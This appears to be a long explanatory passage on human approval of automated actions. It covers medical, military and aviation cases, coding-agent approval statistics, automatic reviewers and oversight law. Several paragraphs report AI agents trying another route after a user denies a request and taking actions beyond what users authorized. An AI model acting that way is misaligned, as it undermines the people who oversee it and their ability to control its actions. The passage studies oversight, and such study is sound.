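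The operators also had plenty of experience that suggested P was harmless. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The manual didn't explain the malfunction codes. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

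If a machine paused only ten times a day, its operator would press P about 2,500 times in a working year. Even a careful operator who read every message slowly would have seen the same misleading display, and would have needed evidence from another source. At Tyler that evidence was the patient, who felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. She could not see or hear the patient because she was in another room, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

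Three weeks later the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom worked, so she heard the patient moaning and ran in without pressing P, but the first burst had already given him a fatal dose. Removing the P key would therefore have spared some patients further radiation, but it would not have prevented the accidents.

Canada's radiation regulator asked for a version of that change in November 1985. It wanted dose-rate faults to suspend treatment, so that nobody could continue by pressing one key. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), responded by letting operators proceed three times instead of five, which gave them no new reason to stop. AECL agreed to the suspension in December 1986, after the US Food and Drug Administration had objected too. The Yakima overdose of January 1987 happened before the change reached that hospital.

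Another shortcut weakened a check at the start of treatment. The operator set up the machine by hand, then typed the same settings at the console, and the computer displayed "verified" if the two matched. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the treatment data by pressing the return key. For any value they copied, the computer was comparing a number with itself. The same thing would happen in the greenhouse if the approval screen prefilled the field for the hand-held pH reading with the probe's figure.

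### Fuses that caught the same error

The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was out of place, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL left many of these out of its successor, the Therac-25, and relied on software checks instead.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared some software, including the error behind the Tyler accidents. If an operator typed "X-ray" by mistake and changed it to "electron" within about eight seconds, parts of the machine kept the old setting. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After two people died from the Tyler accidents, Leveson and Turner report, he traced the blown fuses to the same error. The students had been triggering it by correcting their entries quickly, and the Therac-20's hardware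 had kept the beam off each time.

The Yakima accident had a different cause. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and it skipped the check when the counter was zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes. An interlock with its own wiring would not have depended on the counter.

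After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant and the Canadian regulator had both asked for a separate device to verify the turntable's position. AECL announced one in February 1987, together with a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit to shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse. Before that, it had adjusted the position switches and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed strange striped burns in December 1985, the hospital staff didn't suspect an overdose, partly because of that claim. Sagan's warning that added safeguards can make people take more risks applies here, although the reassurance came mostly from AECL's claim rather than from an added safeguard.

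The Therac-25 accidents are strong evidence that approval is a poor replacement for an interlock, but weaker evidence about how often approval fails. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete. Coding errors of this kind were also unusual. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left something out or mishandled unexpected conditions. An approver has a better chance of catching those, because a person may notice an unexpected condition that is missing from the requirements.

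### Ninety-seven percent approved

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, now generate far more approval requests. Most of their actions are digital, such as editing a file, installing a program or sending data. Users can often restore a deleted file from a backup, so they have less reason to study each request than they would if it involved a tank of acid.

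Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that the figure had risen to 97 percent and explains why an automatic check would replace most of the requests.

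An approval rate of 97 percent could come from an excellent reviewer or a terrible one. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposals are harmful:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals rejected | 30 | 4 |
| Good proposals rejected | 0 | 26 |
| Proposals approved | 970 | 970 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 13% |

Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It bases its claim that users review carelessly on other evidence, including an experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. It also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual commands, so they can evidently refuse requests that they are able to judge.

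That comparison needs some care, since people often reject a plan because they want the task done differently, not because they think it is dangerous. But a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives once per task, while a command may be meaningless to the person approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of problem reports about agents and users' files, recorded uninformative approval requests in 31 of 290 reports. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever is in the script. For a grower, the lesson is probably to review a week's dosing plan carefully as well as the individual doses, since a plan with four times the usual acid is easier to question than one more dose of 400 millilitres.

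People also have practical reasons to stop reading approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent could act freely, similar to an operating envelope. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take six hours. An automatic reviewer rejected seven of the 720. If those decisions were all correct, a person would have approved about a hundred requests for each one worth stopping.

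Many users respond to that burden by getting rid of the requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python", which can do almost anything. These settings are like the grower's phone shortcut. In a log, they appear as fewer interruptions, which looks like progress unless somebody also checks what the rules now allow.

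### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share rises to more than 40 percent among experienced users, according to a summary reproduced in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action in advance to stepping in only when needed. Growing trust is only one possible reason. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may have taken time to change it. People who dislike the agent may also give up early, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group.

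*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to meet a deadline. If so, a company shouldn't take a long run of approvals as proof that its staff trust the agent and are ready to give it more freedom. The study also notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request. In the greenhouse, if the grower rejects 400 millilitres of nitric acid, the AI might next propose a more acidic fertiliser, which could have the same effect on the roots. The grower's rejection should therefore apply to lowering the pH with any substance.

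Users of coding agents do check the agents' work, though, and much of this checking happens once they can see the result. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed logs of real sessions and found that users interrupted Claude Code after 3.5 to 5.2 percent of their prompts, depending on how they were working. They pushed back more often after the agent had finished, in about 46 percent of cases, usually by asking for a correction.

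Trying an AI's output and then correcting it is a sensible way to review a draft program, since the user can throw the draft away. It would also work for greenhouse vents, but not for the acid pump, because the acid's effect only becomes visible in the plants. A grower who is used to correcting a chatbot's drafts may make the mistake of supervising the acid pump the same way.

### About a minute to decide

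Habit builds up over thousands of requests, but an approver can also fail on a single request because there is too little time to check it. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A Patriot battery's control computer classifies whatever its radar detects, and it can either launch missiles by itself or leave the launch to an operator.

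The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, appeared on their screen. It seemed to be coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

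Both pieces of evidence were poor. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards an airfield. The lack of a transponder reply came from a separate system, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either, and the inquiry thought the Tornado's had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for part of its communications equipment, so the crew had no wider picture of the air traffic to compare with the symbol.

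The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. It also faulted the training, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting was dangerous because a real missile would have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew, and the battery, unlike the acid pump, had no safe state to stay in while they decided.

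On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, says that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, but the system was in automatic firing mode and fired once they were ready. If that account is right, the officer released the missiles while believing that the decision to fire was still to come. The students who confused a fully automatic defibrillator with a semi-automatic one made the opposite mistake.

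The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It described the operating method as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low error rate could be far too high. If the system had misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

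The Board recommended more involvement and control by operators, supported by changes to software, displays and training. This makes sense for the F/A-18, where a required decision to fire might have given somebody time to notice the mistake. It would have done little for the Tornado by itself, because people were already involved and launched based on the computer's classification. Better identification of friendly aircraft and tighter criteria would have helped in both cases and reduced the number of decisions anyone had to make in a minute.

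### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

Sometimes a person cannot answer. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, and may be unable to fly for 20 seconds or more. A diving aircraft that loses 250 metres of height per second falls five kilometres in 20 seconds. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond too late or in the wrong direction.

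The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. When that escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre without the pilot's approval and then returns control to the pilot.

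A rough calculation shows why the designers left out a request for approval. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees with its wings level, at 250 metres per second. The radius of a pull-up at n times the force of gravity is approximately

v² / (g(n − 1))

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With n = 5 the radius is about 1,600 metres, and the aircraft loses about 470 metres of height before it levels out. Waiting two seconds for a pilot to approve would cost another 350 metres. The system would have to ask that much earlier, when many pilots who were flying low on purpose would still have the situation under control. They would get frequent needless requests and might learn to dismiss them or switch the system off.

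Acting at the last moment largely avoids this problem. By then, a pilot who is aware of the ground will nearly always have pulled up, so not having done so is evidence that something is wrong. The designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The pilot can override the system by holding a switch on the control stick, which makes it a case of management by exception with a very short deadline.

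In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a training flight over Arizona. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover as his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up, and the student regained consciousness and survived. By mid-2019, the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. The company has an interest in a high count, but these claims are easier to check than most because engineers can use flight recorder data to extend the aircraft's path from the moment the system took over and see whether it would have hit the ground.

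The Patriot and the F-16 both faced decisions with very little time, and they needed different rules:

| | Patriot battery | F-16 ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must recognise | A missile among many friendly aircraft | Terrain in the flight path |
| Main evidence | A radar track and a missing reply | The aircraft's position and a stored map |
| Cost of acting wrongly | A friendly crew may die | The aircraft climbs for a few seconds |
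| Cost of failing to act | The battery may be destroyed | The aircraft crashes |

A shortage of time alone is therefore a poor reason to remove the approver. The F-16's system can act without approval because the ground doesn't move and an unnecessary climb rarely hurts anyone. Its closest greenhouse equivalent is the gas detector that shuts a valve at once, since the greenhouse loses only a little heat if the shutdown was unnecessary.

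Automatic action goes badly wrong when a false reading causes the machine to increase the danger. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly forced the nose down because one sensor on each wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. The pilots could have disabled the system, but this gave them little protection because they first had to work out what was moving the controls while they struggled to keep the aircraft in the air.

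### Finding the approvals that were wrong

The Therac-25 accidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the times when operators pressed P without causing harm or prevented an overdose by refusing to continue. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* have the same limitation. User review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had approved everything in advance, but people rarely report reading a request and correctly rejecting it. The F-16's record has the opposite bias, because people pay more attention when the system saves a pilot than when it annoys one.

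Approval logs include the uneventful cases, but they seldom record whether an approved action turned out to be wrong. Anthropic assembled only 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized to test its automatic check, drawing them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17 percent, and with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample couldn't include actions that nobody noticed, which are the ones an approver is most likely to miss too. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

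Anthropic later had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This is closer to the right comparison than an approval rate, but both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the monitoring flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones. The automatic check would then have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

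Evonik could audit every rejected action and a random sample of approved ones on its simulator, and the same kind of audit would also give a detection rate. Suppose a company's growers reject 30 of 1,000 acid doses, and a later check of the tank data finds that five of those 30 would have been harmful. The company also checks one in five of the 970 approved doses and finds one that was harmful, which suggests about five among all 970. The growers' detection rate is then roughly 50 percent. If the sample had contained three harmful doses instead of one, the estimate would fall to 25 percent, so the company would need more than one audit to get a reliable figure.

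Interlocks provide another source of evidence with almost no extra work. If the grower approves a dose and the flow relay then blocks it, the grower has approved an action that the equipment could not carry out safely. A gate that logs the approval and the block together will record the grower's misses without any planted tests. The blown fuses in Chicago could have provided similar evidence, because they marked treatments that an operator had started and the hardware had stopped. Nobody worked out what the incidents had in common until after the deaths in Texas.

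## What laws, standards and guidance require

Official rules rarely require a person to approve each dangerous action before a machine takes it. Most call for people to be able to understand, overrule and stop the machine. A machine that acts unless someone objects can often meet that standard. For example, UN Regulation 171 permits lane changes both with and without the driver's confirmation.

### Advice for industrial plants

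On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The advice is for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants.

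CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. The reasons are safety, the delays that AI can introduce into processes with strict timing, and the risk that problems escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, the document advises companies to add points where a person steps in, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state.

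If the greenhouse AI adjusts its own rule for how much acid to add, the grower could have it pause whenever the tank probe and a second instrument differ by more than 0.3 pH units. A threshold based on the tank probe alone would be useless once the probe had worn, so the mention of other sensors is probably the most valuable part of this advice. The agencies also recommend training staff to check an AI's output with separate instruments or their own senses.

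The word "limit" leaves each company to decide how much direct control is too much. NSA (2025), a press release from the US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the advice, more firmly tells companies to incorporate a human in the loop into critical decisions. But "human in the loop" can mean someone who approves each action or someone who watches and can intervene. The butadiene plant at Yokkaichi, where operators could stop the AI at any time, might satisfy the second meaning. The advice also sets no minimum detection rate for that person.

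The guidance is stricter about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. "Safety" here means physical safety. The agencies are concerned that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Under this advice, the greenhouse AI could still propose a dose, but a second language model should not replace the grower in deciding whether the dose is safe. The agencies give no error rates to support the advice, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. A company that wanted to depart from it would need test results from equipment like its own.

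Companies should also set minimum levels of AI performance and safety below which they return to non-AI systems. Google's cooling controller had a similar backup. In the greenhouse, the acid pump could stay off until the grower doses by hand. That works only if the grower still knows how, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode such skills.

The agencies also make a stricter recommendation, preferring systems that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access back in. An AI outside the network can analyse the acid pump but can't run it, so a person has to carry out its recommendations. This arrangement is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it brings back the manual work that Google's operators complained about.

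The AI should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. If it acts through the grower's account, a log entry that reads "approved by grower" doesn't show whether the grower or the AI approved the dose.

All of this is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. According to the document, few suitable standards exist because current international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing rather than industrial equipment.

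### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and some AI in products that already need safety checks. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the person in charge of oversight to do the following (the greenhouse examples are not from the Act):

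| What the person must be able to do | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | Know that the AI relies on a single pH probe |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a long run of good doses makes checking feel unnecessary |
| Interpret the output correctly | Distinguish a measured pH from a predicted one |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dose by hand instead |
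| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off the acid pump |

Nothing in this list requires the AI to wait for approval before it acts. An AI that injected acid by itself and then notified the grower might comply, as long as the grower could stop it. But the article also requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A regulator could therefore argue that a stop button is not enough for an irreversible action, and that the acid pump needs approval in advance. The article leaves that judgement to the provider and, if it is disputed, to regulators and courts.

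The duty to stay aware of automation bias is a fairly weak remedy on its own. The pilots who missed bad clearances often lacked clear feedback about what the automation would do, and being aware of the bias wouldn't have given them that feedback. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI becomes harder to supervise as it improves, because people trust more accurate systems more and are then less likely to notice failures. The post is wrong to claim that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, since the article mentions automation bias by name. Its doubt about the remedy is more persuasive. But a provider that only added a warning might not comply, because the article requires systems to be designed for effective oversight, including suitable screens and controls.

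Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A greenhouse worker who could approve doses proposed by an AI but would lose their job for rejecting one wouldn't have real authority.

Article 14 goes beyond two-key approval for remote biometric identification, which can recognise people at a distance from features such as their faces. After the AI proposes a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it before anyone acts on it, so there are at least three keys. The checks must be separate because a second person who simply trusts the first adds little. Even then, two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same file can make the same mistake.

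EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police work, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the check is disproportionate. Some of the most serious consequences of a false match could occur in those areas. Article 14 doesn't require a two-person check for machines, even those that can do serious damage.

### The new dates, and what counts as high-risk

As of October 2026, no high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

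| Kind of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay tied to the readiness of supporting measures, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies therefore know when they must comply, even if the standards meant to help them are late again.

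Many systems already on sale will also be exempt from the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company that first sells an AI for running a water network in November 2027 could sell identical copies in 2029 without the oversight features that a competitor's new system would need. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

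The Omnibus also narrows the idea of a "safety component", which often determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council explain that an AI has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An AI intended only for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't have one. By that reasoning, an AI that shuts off the acid pump during a leak has a safety function, while the one that chooses the dose does not, although a wrong dose could ruin the crop. (The original definition also included components whose failure would endanger people or property, so the provider's stated purpose may not settle every case.)

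A fixed approval list, by contrast, is based on what an action could damage. A provider may describe an AI that doses acid as a tool for higher yields, but the acid can still do the same damage.

### Machines that change as they learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers equipment such as industrial robots but excludes cars, most aircraft and weapons, which have their own rules. It will apply from 20 January 2027, six days later than planned because of a correction, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions.

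The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) includes special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying degrees of autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within a defined task and movement space, which is similar to an operating envelope. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine also may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, in a way that could create a hazard. For example, a tomato-harvesting robot could learn a smoother path to the fruit, but could not raise its own speed limit near people.

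Where relevant, such a machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. That would help an approver, but the machine doesn't have to wait for approval. The manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions made by its safety software and keep the data for a year, so that authorities can check compliance. These records wouldn't necessarily show whether a person had approved an action.

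The general rules on starting a machine come closer to requiring approval. A machine may start, restart after a stop, or significantly change its operating conditions only when somebody deliberately uses a control made for that purpose. But a machine in automatic mode may do all three without a person if this creates no hazard. Deliberately pressing a control doesn't prove that the person has checked anything. The Therac-25's P key would probably have met such a rule, since operators pressed it on purpose.

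The regulation deals better with what the operator can see. From each control position, operators must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone. If they can't, the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. A grower who starts a robot by phone from home can't look behind the tomato rows, so the robot needs to detect people itself or warn them in time to act.

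Manufacturers must also reduce risks in a fixed order. They first eliminate hazards or minimise them through design, then add protective measures against the remaining hazards, and finally warn users about any leftover risk. This order supports the earlier preference for a small acid tank over a request for permission. A company shouldn't substitute a pop-up on the grower's phone for a guard it could have fitted.

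Some machines need a third-party assessment before sale. According to a summary from the European Parliament, this requirement covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as machinery with such systems built in. The assessor examines the machine's compliance, not each action it later takes. The assessment can therefore catch design faults, but it can't check whether someone is standing beside a robot when it moves.

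Under the Omnibus, Article 14 also won't apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Unless the Commission acts early, machine builders will have to follow the rules on movement limits and correction for about 18 months before a full equivalent of Article 14 applies. The Commission could require approval in advance for some machines, but the Omnibus doesn't oblige it to.

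### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on such weapons, the US government explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

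The directive's categories roughly match management by consent and management by exception. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although a missile may guide itself after launch. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, while a person watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Other autonomous weapons need no further input once someone has activated them.

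Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Their approval covers a whole weapon system, much as a grower's decision about the operating envelope covers many vent movements. The officials have more time than an operator in combat, but they can't see the situation in which the weapon will fire. If they misjudge the weapon's ability to recognise friendly aircraft, the mistake will affect every crew that uses it.

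The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes sense because a person may have no time to approve each shot. But the loss of the British Tornado to a Patriot battery showed that such weapons still need to identify friendly aircraft reliably.

The directive binds the Defense Department's own staff and organisations. The department can revise it without Congress because it isn't a statute. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

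### Principles for AI agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities for AI safety, written after an international meeting in Singapore in May and published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also present a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which can affect other systems directly.

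The companion report lists ten principles. One is human oversight, which it separates from interruptibility (being able to stop an agent) and legibility (being able to understand it). This distinction is useful because a grower may have a working stop button and still not understand the AI's reasons. Another principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, for example by withholding the acid pump's password.

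An agent that works for hours may take thousands of actions, so a person can't realistically approve them all. Sorting them by risk and reversibility, as UT Austin's tiers do, is more practical.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which may make the oversight itself hard for people to understand and verify. In the greenhouse, an automatic reviewer might send the grower only two of the AI's 300 proposals. The grower could check both carefully and still not know whether the reviewer had handled the other 298 well.

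The main report describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". The companion report draws on companies' existing practices and states that the evidence behind its principles varies considerably. Neither report is binding. Expert agreement is a reason to consider a practice, but an operator would still have to test it.

### The texts side by side

| Text | What it reserves for people | Who must do it | Binding? | Applies from |
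|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial guidance by CISA and partners | A role in critical decisions | Operators and engineers | No | December 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The power to override and stop high-risk AI | Competent people with training and authority | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, biometric check | Confirmation of a match before anyone acts on it | At least two competent people, with exceptions | Yes | December 2027 |
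| Machinery Regulation | Deliberate starts outside automatic mode, and correction at all times | Mainly the operator | Yes | January 2027, with AI additions by August 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Judgement over the use of force, and senior review of many autonomous weapons | Commanders, operators and senior officials | Within the Defense Department | 2012, revised January 2023 |
| Singapore Consensus | Human oversight, as a principle | No legally designated person | No | July 2026 |

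Of these rules, only the biometric check bars anyone from using an AI's output until a separate person has confirmed it in each case. It applies to a system that identifies people, and the rules for the acid pump, the robot and the missile are looser. A second check is easier to require for identification because identification can often wait a few minutes. Many industrial actions can wait too, so lawmakers could require approval for a short list of irreversible ones without slowing down the rest.

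### A rule on paper and an approver in practice

A company can satisfy a human oversight requirement without showing that the overseer catches any errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works.

For the greenhouse, a checklist might include a stop button, a completed training course for the grower and an on-screen warning about automation bias. A grower who approved every dose without reading it could still pass. An experiment with planted test doses would reveal the problem, but it would cost more and might need repeating after an update to the AI or the screen.

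As a compromise, the provider could run a large experiment on its approval screen before selling it, to see whether the screen is confusing. Each customer could then run a few harmless tests a year to find any grower who has stopped reading it. If regulators accept a checklist alone, companies will have much less reason to pay for the experiment or the tests.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

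In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they had two problems. People are often unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them, and the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems that they should perhaps not use at all. The person overseeing the system may then take the blame for failures that somebody else designed into it.

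The second problem is that approval can be better than direct automatic control and still be worse than not dosing at all. A cost calculation that compares only approval and direct control can easily miss this. With the earlier acid figures, direct control loses about $150 per dose on average, after counting the benefit of good doses. An approver who catches half the harmful doses reduces the loss to about $66. Approval therefore saves $84 per dose, but skipping the dose would lose nothing on this scale. The approver would have to catch about 83 percent of harmful doses before using the AI was better than leaving the pump off.

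Whether the approval rule helps therefore depends on what the grower would have done without it. If the grower would have run the AI anyway, the rule saves $84 per dose. If the grower, or an inspector, accepted the AI only because "a human approves everything", the rule leads to a loss of $66 per dose. The second case is the strongest part of Green's argument, and it applies even when the approver does some good.

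Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public could then review the decision. Public review of every dosing system would be excessive for a private greenhouse, but the greenhouse could reasonably ask the supplier for a measured detection rate.

One reply is that people may have jobs besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person can also take responsibility, protect the dignity of those affected or deliberately slow a process. The earlier example of the worker and the pesticide fogging fits this reply. But these other jobs don't justify a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent accidents. A law should specify which job the person has, because a signature that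 establishes responsibility may do nothing to stop a bad dose.

People may oversee badly because designers give them poor tools. The pilots in the MIT experiment noticed thunderstorms far more reliably than routing errors, so better evidence might help the same people oversee better. This is a good argument against giving up on oversight, and it is consistent with Green's demand for evidence, because only testing can show which kind of task an approver faces.

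Green was writing about government decisions, many of which affect people's rights or benefits. Green's objection is probably weaker for physical machines, provided that the approver has an independent measurement. An official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a crime may have no independent way to check it before deciding, but a grower can put a meter in the tank, and an interlock can stop the pump if both the AI and the grower are wrong. If the grower has only the AI's screen, the objection applies almost in full.

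Regulators could apply Green's test without banning the AI or requiring a person to approve everything. They could let a supplier sell the dosing system with the acid function switched off, then allow the function once tests show that approvers catch enough harmful doses to make using it better than leaving the pump off. With the figures above, approvers would have to catch at least 83 percent of harmful doses. If growers can't reach that rate, the supplier could use a smaller tank to reduce the possible loss and apply again.
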